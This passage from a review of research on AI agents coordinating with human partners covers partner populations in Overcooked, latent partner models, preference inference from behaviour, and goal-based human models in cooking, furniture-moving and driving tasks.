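Suppose a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent. The regret is the difference, 60, a sign that this partner has a workable convention the agent has not learned. Another partner stands in a corner. It scores 0 with its copy and perhaps 20 with an agent that does all the work, so the regret is −20. An adversary that minimised the score with the agent would choose the partner in the corner, from whom the agent has little to learn. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried that version, the adversary did settle on such partners, and the agent it trained did much worse with a human proxy. When the adversary maximised regret instead, it moved between regions of the latent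 space during training, presumably because the agent kept learning to handle the partners the adversary found.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the agent with 40 people on the same two layouts. On Multi-Strategy Counter it scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method. On Counter Circuit it was not significantly better than GAMMA or the maximum-entropy population, which they attribute to all three scoring close to the maximum. The GAMMA agent in this comparison had no human data, so the study does not show whether searching for difficult partners helps more than a few recordings of people.

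The search also inherits the gaps in the original population, which can be large. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a game in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. The goals can be divided among the agents in 24 ways. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play but 236 in cross-play, and those trained with GAMMA scored 943 and 146.

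Kang and colleagues vary their training partners by penalising them for coming near certain states, so the partners have to find another way to finish the task. As training goes on, the method penalises fewer of the states that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because a partner that avoids them is of little use. In the goal-sharing game, agents trained with these partners scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Cross-play between runs of one method is a mild test, but the older methods did very badly on it.

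### From what the partner has done to a list of numbers

Varied practice only helps if the agent can tell its partners apart. One way to do this is to have an encoder turn the interaction history into a latent representation, z, which the policy uses together with the current situation to choose an action. GAMMA's agent isn't given an explicit representation and relies on its own memory instead. When Liang and colleagues tried giving it z directly, it learned faster at first but got worse with further training because it had overfitted to the encoder.

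He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, made the explicit version work in simulation. In their main task, a robot arm on a wheelchair scratches an itch for someone who can move only one arm and the upper chest. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot receives a reward for helping during training, but gets none with a new person and has to work out the itch's location from how that person moves.

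At each moment, the encoder reads the last four timesteps, including what the robot sensed, how the person moved and what the robot did, and compresses them into four numbers. A decoder uses these numbers to predict the person's next movement, and the robot's policy uses them to choose its own. Training reduces the squared error of the decoder's prediction, with a KL term like GAMMA's to keep the encodings of similar people close together. The encoder, decoder and policy train together, and the policy also imitates an expert robot that is given the itch's location.

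Some earlier methods predicted rewards, but the robot cannot see a new person's reward. It can see their movements, so an encoder that predicts movements can keep learning after training ends. He and colleagues let the robot work with each new simulated person for 2,500 timesteps, about two and a half minutes, and then updated the networks one to five times.

The simulated people came from training a human policy and a robot policy together, with both given the itch's location. A penalty on effort made some of these people less active than others. The robot then trained with people whose itch was in three of four portions of the arm, and those whose itch was in the fourth counted as "unfamiliar". In a simpler task, a robot pushes a person towards a hidden target while the person pushes back at right angles to the target's direction. The test likewise covers a quarter of the circle that training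 left out.

The table gives results with unfamiliar people, scaled so that a robot that knows the hidden information scores 1. The comparison in the first column is a robot with a memory but no separate latent representation.

| Task | Memory only | With latent representation | After adapting to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a hidden target | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Itch somewhere along a line | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
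| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Itch anywhere, people of varying activity | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The latent representation clearly helped, but the gains from adapting were small and, with only three training runs per method, often within the noise. Prediction contributed less than the design suggests. When He and colleagues removed only the prediction loss, the scores on the three itch tasks were 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25, almost the same as before. Training the encoder first and then freezing it lowered the scores much more, to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11. The encoder apparently has to train together with the policy to learn which information about a person is useful to the policy.

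All the people in these tests were simulated, and the unfamiliar ones differed from the familiar ones mainly in where they itched, which is arguably a new goal rather than a new kind of person. The experiment shows that a latent representation can generalise to a nearby goal left out of training, as long as the robot, the body and the meaning of the movements stay the same. He and colleagues expect the method to work best with people similar to the training population, and say it mainly lacks realistic simulated movement.

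### When an agent models its partner without being told to

An agent may not need an encoder trained to predict people if its ordinary memory can serve the same purpose. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of agents trained only on the game's reward. Each agent is a *recurrent* network, whose memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from one timestep to the next. Nothing in the training explicitly required the network to use this memory to model a partner.

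The partners were programs that could do two jobs in Overcooked, preparing ingredients and serving soup, at different speeds. One partner might act at every timestep when serving but only at every ninth when preparing. The agent could not see these speeds, but it had an extra action that set which job the partner was doing.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained *linear probes* to find out what the agent remembered. A linear probe is a simple model that predicts one fact, here the partner's speed at one of the jobs, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the network stores that fact in an accessible form. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner.

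The accuracy depended heavily on whether the agent could assign the jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a second kind of agent with the same variety of partners but without the ability to assign jobs. This agent could still observe the partner's speed at each job, because the partner switched jobs halfway through. But its hidden state held much less information about those speeds, even less than the hidden state of an agent trained with only one partner.

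The reward explains this. If the agent can give its partner the job the partner does faster, knowing the partner's speeds leads to more soups, so training strengthens whatever helps the network remember those speeds. If the agent cannot influence who does what, knowing them changes few of its decisions and adds little reward. Similarly, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it needed its partner less and learned to play in a way that ignored the partner's abilities.

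A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. The agent's choices are evidence that it does, since partners spent more time on the job they were faster at. In another test, the partner's strengths switched halfway through a game. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner to the other job. The agents in that test had seen such switches in training.

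Even agents that could see only the square they were standing on adapted to partners of varying competence. They could take on more of the work themselves, although they had no extra action. They delivered an average of 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a similar agent trained with one partner and 1.1 for an agent without memory.

No people took part in these experiments, and few people would let a machine reassign their job at any moment. An agent can influence a person in milder ways, such as by filling one pot and leaving the other. The kitchen layout probably determines whether this is enough to make partner modelling worthwhile. If walls limit each cook to one job, an agent may have little reason to learn about its partner.

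### Changing one's mind about a partner during a game

People also change their approach mid-game, and an agent that is already sure what kind of partner it has may be slow to notice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called TALENTS, in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) develops the method further.

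Like GAMMA, TALENTS first trains an encoder and decoder on games from a simulated population. It then clusters the latent representations and treats each cluster as a type of partner. A single agent trains with partners generated from every cluster and receives each partner's cluster label, so it learns a separate response to each type.

With a new partner, the agent has to find the type for itself. It does not run the partner's history through the encoder, because human play can differ enough from the training games to give misleading results. Instead, each type makes a prediction about the partner's next action, and the agent keeps a weight for each type that reflects how well its predictions have done. After every action, it updates the weights in two stages:

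v_c = w_c · exp(−η · loss_c), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

new w_c = (1 − α) · v_c + α / K

Here w_c is the weight of type c, and loss_c is −ln of the probability of the partner's actual action under type c. K is the number of types, η is the learning rate, and α is a small number. The agent plays its response to the type with the most weight.

The second stage, called *fixed share*, takes a little weight from every type and divides it equally among all types. Suppose there are two types, A and B, with η = 1, and the partner acts like A for 20 actions. A gives each of these actions a probability of 0.8, and B gives each 0.2. Without sharing, the odds in favour of A grow to 4²⁰, about a trillion to one. If the partner then starts to act like B, with the probabilities reversed, B takes the lead only after 21 actions. With sharing at α = 0.02, the weight of B never falls below 0.01,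 and B takes the lead after three actions.

A test with simulated partners supports this. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, the version without sharing kept its old belief and scored lower than the full method in the second half.

In the human study, 119 participants each played three four-minute games in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, since people manage only three or four actions in the time the game allows for ten. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with an agent trained directly on the population. Participants also rated TALENTS above the directly trained agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked.

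The method did badly with simulated partners in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. It scored 57 when trained with the population of varied preferences, while the directly trained agent scored 79. The researchers think many of the generated partners were too unskilled to complete a soup, which left the agent with little reward to learn from.

Fixed share also has a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse its predictions can be than those of the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight. The researchers take this to mean that, with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than its response to the closest type it knows. But the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the predictions, not how many soups that response will produce, and the closest type may still be very different from the person.

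### One kitchen at a time

Nearly all of these experiments tested the agent in the same kitchen, and with the same recipes, as in training. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can adapt to partners on a single task but do not infer human preferences in general. The partner populations are limited in the same way, because a partner trained by self-play in one kitchen learns the routes of that kitchen. A new kitchen usually requires training a new population, a new agent and, if the method uses one, a new generative model. In the GAMMA study, training the agent alone took about a day.

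The latent representations are also tied to the task. If one of the numbers in z comes to distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise players, it has no clear meaning in a kitchen without a ring. Other numbers might reflect more lasting traits, such as how fast a person works or whether they prefer tomatoes. But training in a single kitchen doesn't push the encoder to separate these traits from local habits, because both are equally useful for predicting what the person will do there.

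To test how much of a representation carries over, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest saving an agent's hidden state at the end of a game and using it to start the next game with the same partner. The result could then be compared with that of an agent that starts afresh. They also propose trying this across tasks, but have left it to future work.

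## Why a human model fails when the task changes

A human model can predict someone well in one kitchen and badly in another, for at least three reasons. The model may have tied the person's actions to particular places, so it can't make useful predictions once the layout changes. It may have learned a habit without the reason for it, when what the person does next depends on that reason. Or the habit may have been a convention for choosing between certain options, and the new task may have changed those options.

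### Actions tied to places

You could describe how a colleague cooks as a list of moves (left from the onions, three steps down, turn right) or as a rule (take each onion to the nearest pot with room in it). Both descriptions fit every recording from that kitchen, so training a network only on those recordings does little to favour the rule. In a mirror image of the kitchen, the rule still works, but the list of moves leads into a wall.

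An agent that has learned something like the list will fail on a new task even with a partner it knows well. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained an agent on one of the standard Overcooked layouts and tested it on all five, and its score fell steeply. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on single layouts, and these also failed on 100 new ones.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues built the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge to measure how well agents do in kitchens they have never seen. A program generates the training kitchens by placing up to 15 walls on a grid, then the two players, then one or two each of the serving points, onions, pots and bowls, in that order. The test kitchens are the five standard layouts and 32 others, many of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of one another.

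They compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens:

- Domain randomisation draws them at random.
- Prioritised Level Replay also draws them at random, but returns to those where the agent seems to have most left to learn.
- ACCEL makes small changes to earlier kitchens, such as adding a wall or moving a pot.
- PAIRED trains a second network to design kitchens where one of two student teams does much better than the other, a sign that the kitchen is hard but possible.

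Each agent trained for about 400 million timesteps, then played the five standard layouts with a copy of itself as the partner. The best agent, trained with PAIRED, averaged 13.1 points, less than the value of one soup. Agents trained in random kitchens averaged 4.2, and those from the other two methods stayed below 1. The same network scored 217 when it trained directly on the five test layouts, so it could learn the task.

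Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained agents with Jha and colleagues' generator, which keeps the walls of a standard layout and moves the objects and players. These agents averaged 0.46 on the 32 other kitchens. Training with many positions for the pots and onions apparently did not prepare them for unfamiliar walls.

For the test with new partners, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used Fictitious Co-Play to train 24 agents of low, medium and high skill on each standard layout. The table shows the average scores with these partners. The random player's score shows roughly how much the partners achieve by themselves.

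| Layout | Random player | Best agent trained on generated kitchens | Agent trained on the test layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7.4 | 45.7 | 126.4 |
| Cramped Room | 66.0 | 72.2 | 120.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 20.5 | 24.0 | 59.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.9 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 |

Averaged over the layouts, the best agent scored 31 with these unfamiliar partners, more than twice what it scored with a copy of itself. The partners had trained in the test kitchen and could do much of the cooking alone, whereas two copies of the agent both played poorly there. An agent can therefore score well with a new partner in a new kitchen because the partner is doing most of the cooking. The agent was clearly better than a random player only in Asymmetric Advantages.

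The last column shows the effect of changing only the partner. The agent trained on the test layouts fell from 217 with its own copy to an average of 70 with unfamiliar partners, although the kitchens were familiar. A new partner and a new kitchen each reduce performance severely, but we can learn little about an agent's human model when the agent can hardly deliver a soup in a new kitchen.

A common complaint about this test is that some generated kitchens are impossible. If a wall cuts off the only pot, nobody can make soup, and the agent learns nothing from trying. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens could not be solved, and many others required long, inefficient routes. They deliberately did not check whether kitchens were solvable, following earlier research in which the method must also find useful training tasks.

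However, the generator in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* removes objects that nobody can reach and runs a path-finding algorithm to check each kitchen before accepting it. The paper's best agent outscored three alternatives in four of the five unseen kitchens when playing with 20 real people. Impossible kitchens probably explain only part of the low scores in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' test, since three quarters of the random kitchens were solvable and the agents still learned very little that transferred.

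### One habit, three explanations

An agent that can cook in any kitchen may still misjudge its partner. Suppose Ana has played twenty cooking games with the same colleague and has never picked up a tomato. She might dislike handling tomatoes, or be unable to, perhaps because of an allergy. Or her colleague may always have fetched them while she did something else. In the formal game, a dislike is part of her reward, an inability is part of the transition rule, and a division of labour depends on what she expects her partner to do.

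All three explanations fit the twenty games perfectly, and they would fit two thousand more from the same kitchen equally well. A clone of Ana learns only that she almost never picks up a tomato, not why, so in a new kitchen it will probably behave as if she cannot.

Now Ana moves to a kitchen that serves only tomato soup, with the agent as her partner. The tomatoes are beside her but far from the agent. The pair must carry tomatoes to the pot, fetch dishes and serve the soup. The agent can either leave the tomatoes to Ana and do the serving, or fetch the tomatoes itself. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

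| Why Ana never picked up tomatoes | What she does in the new kitchen | Agent leaves the tomatoes to her | Agent fetches the tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her colleague always did | Carries them, because they are beside her | 200 | 80 |
| She cannot | Looks for dishes to carry and never touches a tomato | 0 | 120 |
| She dislikes it | Looks for dishes, and carries tomatoes only once it is clear that nobody else will | 140 | 120 |

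If Ana left the tomatoes alone only because her colleague used to fetch them, an agent that fetches them gets in her way. Both of them crowd round the pot while finished soups wait, and the pair loses 120 points. If she left them alone because she cannot pick them up, an agent that expects her to fetch them will wait forever, and the pair also loses 120 points.

If Ana dislikes fetching tomatoes, leaving that job to her earns 20 more points, but she spends the game doing it, and the score does not measure how she feels about that. An agent that is supposed to help Ana, and not just earn points with her, might do better to fetch the tomatoes itself and accept the lower score.

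If the three explanations are equally likely, leaving the tomatoes to Ana scores 113 points on average and fetching them scores 107. An agent that knew the correct explanation and chose the higher-scoring action each time would average 153. Knowing the explanation therefore adds about 40 points, or two soups, even though it made no difference in the old kitchen.

Switching to another recipe is not always safe. If the new kitchen also allowed onion soup, an agent that assumed Ana dislikes tomatoes might start making it. If she doesn't actually dislike them, she might then add a tomato and ruin the soup.

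The agent could also experiment by staying away from the tomatoes for a few seconds. If Ana picks one up straight away, her colleague's old role was probably the reason. If she doesn't, the agent still can't tell a dislike from an inability. It would have to wait longer, until the soup clearly depended on her, and even then a strong enough dislike would look like an inability.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

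Watching Ana in enough different kitchens would usually show which of the three possible reasons is right, because each predicts different behaviour in some kitchen. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some other explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of watching can tell them apart.

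They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The *planner* p turns wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, an explanation of the person is any pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

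The first part of the proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores it and always returns π. Together they produce exactly the observed behaviour, so everything the person does is compatible with any possible set of wants.

An obvious reply is that such a planner is absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three strange explanations do very well by this measure:

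- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running p on R produces π, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to compute π. It therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the strange explanations is that program plus a few extra lines, so each is close to the shortest possible. This holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

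A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their result but do not prove it. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce such differences.

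Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. Define the reversed planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Suppose a planner p and a reward function R explain a person's behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Then −p and −R explain it equally well, because (−p)(−R) = p(R). Reversing both adds only two minus signs to the program that describes the person. For example, if Ana dislikes tomatoes and is good at avoiding them, she behaves in every kitchen exactly as she would if she loved tomatoes and were consistently terrible at getting what she wants.

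The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy an agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. An agent that cannot rule out any reward function therefore cannot rule out a loss that large.

The theorem matters less for an agent that only needs to predict its partner than for one that is supposed to serve the partner's own wishes. The two Anas behave identically, so a best response to one is a best response to the other, and the rules of Overcooked already specify the shared score. In practice the theorem also matters for prediction, because no observer knows a person's whole policy. An agent that has seen Ana in three kitchens needs some account of her wants and abilities to predict what she will do in a fourth, because a description of her past behaviour alone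 does not predict it.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*: beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot supply. One common assumption is that people usually pick the better action and that their errors are random. This gives definite answers, but they consider it too strong because many human errors are systematic. They hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. People must already share some such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

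Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in, although Bob is betting as though his is stronger. Two opposite motives could explain her choice. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead.

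An observer would know Alice's motive if they could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. But they would have to know which part of her thinking represents the cards, which is hard to work out for a human brain. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would normally reveal her motive too, but only if the observer assumes she is competent enough to lose when she wants to.

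### Conventions whose options have changed

An agent may know that its partner behaves a certain way because of a convention and still not know what the partner will do next. Suppose two cooks always go clockwise round a ring-shaped corridor because they once settled on that direction. In a new kitchen, the pot has moved, so the clockwise route takes twelve steps and the anticlockwise route takes six. Under the old convention they would still go clockwise, but they needed a convention only because both directions were equally good, which is no longer true.

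Some people will keep to their habit and others will take the shorter route. A human model that has learned to predict clockwise movement will be wrong about the second group, and one that predicts efficient routes will be wrong about the first. If the agent predicts the wrong route, the two cooks meet head-on in the corridor, even though each is following a sensible rule.

A convention can also fail to apply to a new task. Two players can use "go to the upper one" to choose between two goals when one is above the other. If the goals are side by side, the players need a new convention, and the old one doesn't determine what it will be.

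A small foraging game used by Zhang and colleagues helps separate this cause from a dependence on places. Two players move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stop on the same one. The researchers kept some goal positions and partners out of training, then tested every combination. All the methods did well with familiar partners and positions.

Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, even with a familiar partner. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions coped with new positions but scored lower with new partners. Training on many positions had taught them to find the goals, but each pair could still develop its own way of choosing between them. With new positions and a new partner, these self-play agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and partners.

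The same thing happens in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues trained a group of agents by self-play on many kitchens and placed them in the same situation in the Counter Circuit kitchen, just below a pot, facing left and holding an onion. Even after training on varied kitchens, some agents preferred to go left and others preferred to turn to the pot.

### New people and new objects in Moving Out

Overcooked has little physical variation because every onion is identical. In *Moving Out*, two players push and carry objects into a goal area in a two-dimensional world with realistic physics. One player can move a small object alone, a medium object moves faster with two players, and a large object needs both. The 12 maps require players to hand objects over in narrow passages, decide when to help, or turn a large object together to fit it round a corner.

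The first test has fixed objects and uses more than 1,000 recordings of 36 students. Their conventions differed even on the same map. On one, many pairs moved two small objects first and then returned to carry a medium one together, while others began with a medium one. Agents cloned from these recordings sometimes mixed the two approaches, so one player went to a medium object while the other went off with a small one.

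To measure how well agents cope with new people, the researchers paired agents that had learned from different halves of the participants. The table gives the share of objects delivered, with medium and large objects counting double. The diffusion policy is a kind of clone that can represent several ways of acting in the same situation. BASS, the researchers' own method, builds on it.

| Method | Partner trained on the same people | Partner trained on other people | Change |
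|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 0.213 | 0.143 | −33% |
| Clone with a memory | 0.237 | 0.164 | −31% |
| Diffusion policy | 0.323 | 0.256 | −21% |
| BASS | 0.350 | 0.301 | −14% |

The maps and objects were the same in both columns, so the drop comes from the change of people alone.

BASS creates extra training examples by swapping a partner's moves between two recordings in which the other player starts and finishes a stretch of play in the same places. During a game, it considers four possible actions, predicts what the partner will do, and uses a learned model of the physics to estimate the result. It then takes the action that would leave the objects closest to the goal. It can predict the partner's move by running the agent's own policy with the two players' positions swapped, which assumes the partner would do what the agent would do in their place.

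The second test changes the objects. Four expert players recorded 720 games with varied objects, and the test maps contain combinations that never appear in those games. For example, the recordings might include small stars and large squares but no large stars. New objects can also change what a partner's behaviour means, so the agent has to understand the object to interpret the partner correctly. Someone standing still is probably waiting for help if they have a large object, but not if they have a small one.

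The researchers also replaced parts of BASS to see how much each contributed. The agents in this comparison learned from all the recordings for their test, so they scored higher than in the split by participant.

| Version of BASS | Fixed objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in place of the partner model | 0.397 | 0.365 |
| Learned partner model and learned physics | 0.503 | 0.435 |
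| The game's own physics engine in place of the learned physics | 0.542 | 0.533 |

With fixed objects, removing the partner model lowered the score by 0.106, while perfect physics would have raised it by only 0.039. With new objects, removing the partner model lowered the score by 0.070, and perfect physics would have raised it by 0.099. The agent's understanding of the objects had apparently become its weaker part. The two sets of results come from different players and recordings, so the comparison is rough. The second group of agents was also not tested on objects it had trained with, so the results don't show how much the new objects lowered its score.

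The researchers then had 32 people play with the diffusion policy and with BASS. In the version with fixed objects, pairs completed 0.386 of the task with the diffusion policy and 0.651 with BASS. Participants complained that the diffusion policy held on to objects during a handover, ignored them when they needed help, and failed to grasp unfamiliar objects. BASS reduced failed handovers from 80 to 34 per cent and failed grasps from 91 to 48 per cent. Failures to help fell least, from 69 to 56 per cent. In one such case, a person was slowly dragging an object while the agent went to pick up smaller ones.

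## Human models that assume the person is pursuing a goal

A human model can predict a person's behaviour in a new kitchen only if it contains something that stays the same there. The person's goal often does, even when routes and positions change. A goal-based human model describes what the person wants and how they choose actions to get it. In a new task, the agent keeps both descriptions, works out what each action would now achieve, and predicts the person's behaviour from that. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that a reward function transfers better than a policy.

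### The Boltzmann model

The most common rule for how people choose is the *Boltzmann model*, in which people take better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a), the value of action a in situation s, is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action if they act well from then on. β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best one.

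Suppose Ana is holding an onion and has three options.

| Action | Value | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the left pot | 3 | 55% | 88% |
| Go to the right pot | 2 | 33% | 12% |
| Stand still | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.5, the three exponentials are e^1.5 = 4.48, e^1 = 2.72 and e^0 = 1. They add up to 8.20, so the left pot's probability is 4.48/8.20, or 55 per cent. At β = 2, the exponentials are 403, 54.6 and 1, and the same one-point advantage makes the left pot more than seven times as likely as the right one.

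Now Ana moves to a kitchen where a wall makes the left pot awkward to reach. The left pot's value falls to 1, and the right pot's rises to 3. With β still at 2, the model predicts that she will go right 98 per cent of the time. To predict this, the agent needs the floor plan and a way to compute the values, but no recordings of Ana in the new kitchen. In a shared task, it also needs an assumption about what Ana expects her partner to do, because her expectation affects what each action is worth to her.

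*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the formula. One describes someone who has to spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper also argues that an agent needs a richer model to infer people's preferences accurately.

The agent usually has to infer the goal first. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for the reward function that best explains the recorded actions, assuming the person chooses actions according to a rule such as the Boltzmann model. As with Ana's tomatoes, several reward functions may explain the recordings from one setting equally well.

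*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Its method first collects demonstrations in every available setting in turn, then chooses the setting that should reveal most about the parts of the goal that are still uncertain. To learn equally transferable goals, it needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the methods it was compared with.

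### Predicting another driver

The extra assumptions in a goal-based model need justification, since a network could learn to predict the person's actions without them. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in simulated driving. A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a car with a human driver. Further ahead, two trucks occupy the middle and right lanes. The robot does best if it merges left in front of the person, which works only if the person slows down to make room.

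The human driver is simulated by a program that plans five steps ahead to avoid the other car, keep to the middle of a lane, make progress, drive smoothly and stay on the road. The goal-based model starts with these goals and only has to learn how much each one matters. The black-box model is a network that predicts the driver's plan from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. Both models first learned from recordings of the simulated driver driving alone.

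The robot that used the goal-based model merged in front of the person without any further data. Its model assumed that the person wanted to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the person would make room. The black-box model had no data on how the person reacted to other cars, and its robot waited for the person to pass.

Swamy and colleagues then added recordings in which the robot drove at a constant speed near the person. These improved the goal-based model but not the black box. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help the black box either, because the robot never tried to merge in front of the person and so recorded no examples of the person yielding. The black box matched the goal-based model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already used the best merging strategy. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based model.

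The goal-based model had an unfair advantage in these first tests because the simulated driver matched its assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one looked only a single step ahead, one panicked when a car came close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based model still did better at first. With enough data, the black-box model matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

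Some of this robustness was luck. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged, which earned it more reward over the whole drive. Because the robot planned only a few steps ahead, it would not have merged if the prediction had been accurate. On a real road, expecting an aggressive driver to yield could cause a crash.

In a last test, models trained with the original driver were used with the changed drivers without retraining, and the goal-based model generally kept more of its performance. The road and the trucks stayed the same, so this tested generalisation to new people. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform better in general once they have enough of the right data. The goal-based model has an advantage in situations the data does not cover, provided the researchers have listed roughly what the driver cares about.

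### Learning a person's systematic errors

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An agent that assumes people make only random errors cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

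An agent that models a person's bias can correct for it, and may even benefit from it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the agent can't tell from the move which reward they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the agent can infer their preference.

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from behaviour. The method needs extra assumptions because behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann had proved. It assumes that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. It also needs either some tasks with known goals or the assumption that the person plans nearly optimally.

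Each task was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around these grids. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a short way ahead, some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule. A neural network learned to plan as the person did, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make this network reproduce the person's behaviour.

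The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned when it planned perfectly for the inferred goal. The planner is a neural network in every column, so the comparison isolates the effect of the assumption.

| Simulated person | Assume a perfect planner | Assume a Boltzmann planner | Learn the errors, some goals known | Learn the errors, no goals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
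| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Gives in to small rewards, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |

Learning the person's errors beat both fixed assumptions on average. It helped most with people who made random errors and gave in to small rewards, provided the agent knew some of the goals. Assuming that the person planned perfectly worked about as well when the person made no random errors, probably because such a person usually ended up at the best square, which revealed the goal. When the agent knew no goals, the network had to start out imitating a perfect planner, or the result fell to 3 per cent or less.

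Using a neural network reduced the reward recovered, because the network only approximates planning. For a perfect planner, an exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the learned versions. The exact calculation also beat the learned versions for all five people whose planning was biased but not noisy, even though it wrongly assumed that they planned perfectly. It failed badly with some of the noisy people, recovering only 9 per cent of the reward for the Boltzmann planner.

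Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards, and asked each method to predict the person's next move. For the perfect planner, one network that had started from scratch predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for the other networks. Yet the goals it had inferred were almost useless. Its errors about the goal and the planning had apparently cancelled out. A model that infers the wrong goal can therefore still make good predictions in a new layout.

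The study used only simulated people. It also assumed that a person plans the same way everywhere, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption because people probably have different habits and biases for different tasks.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

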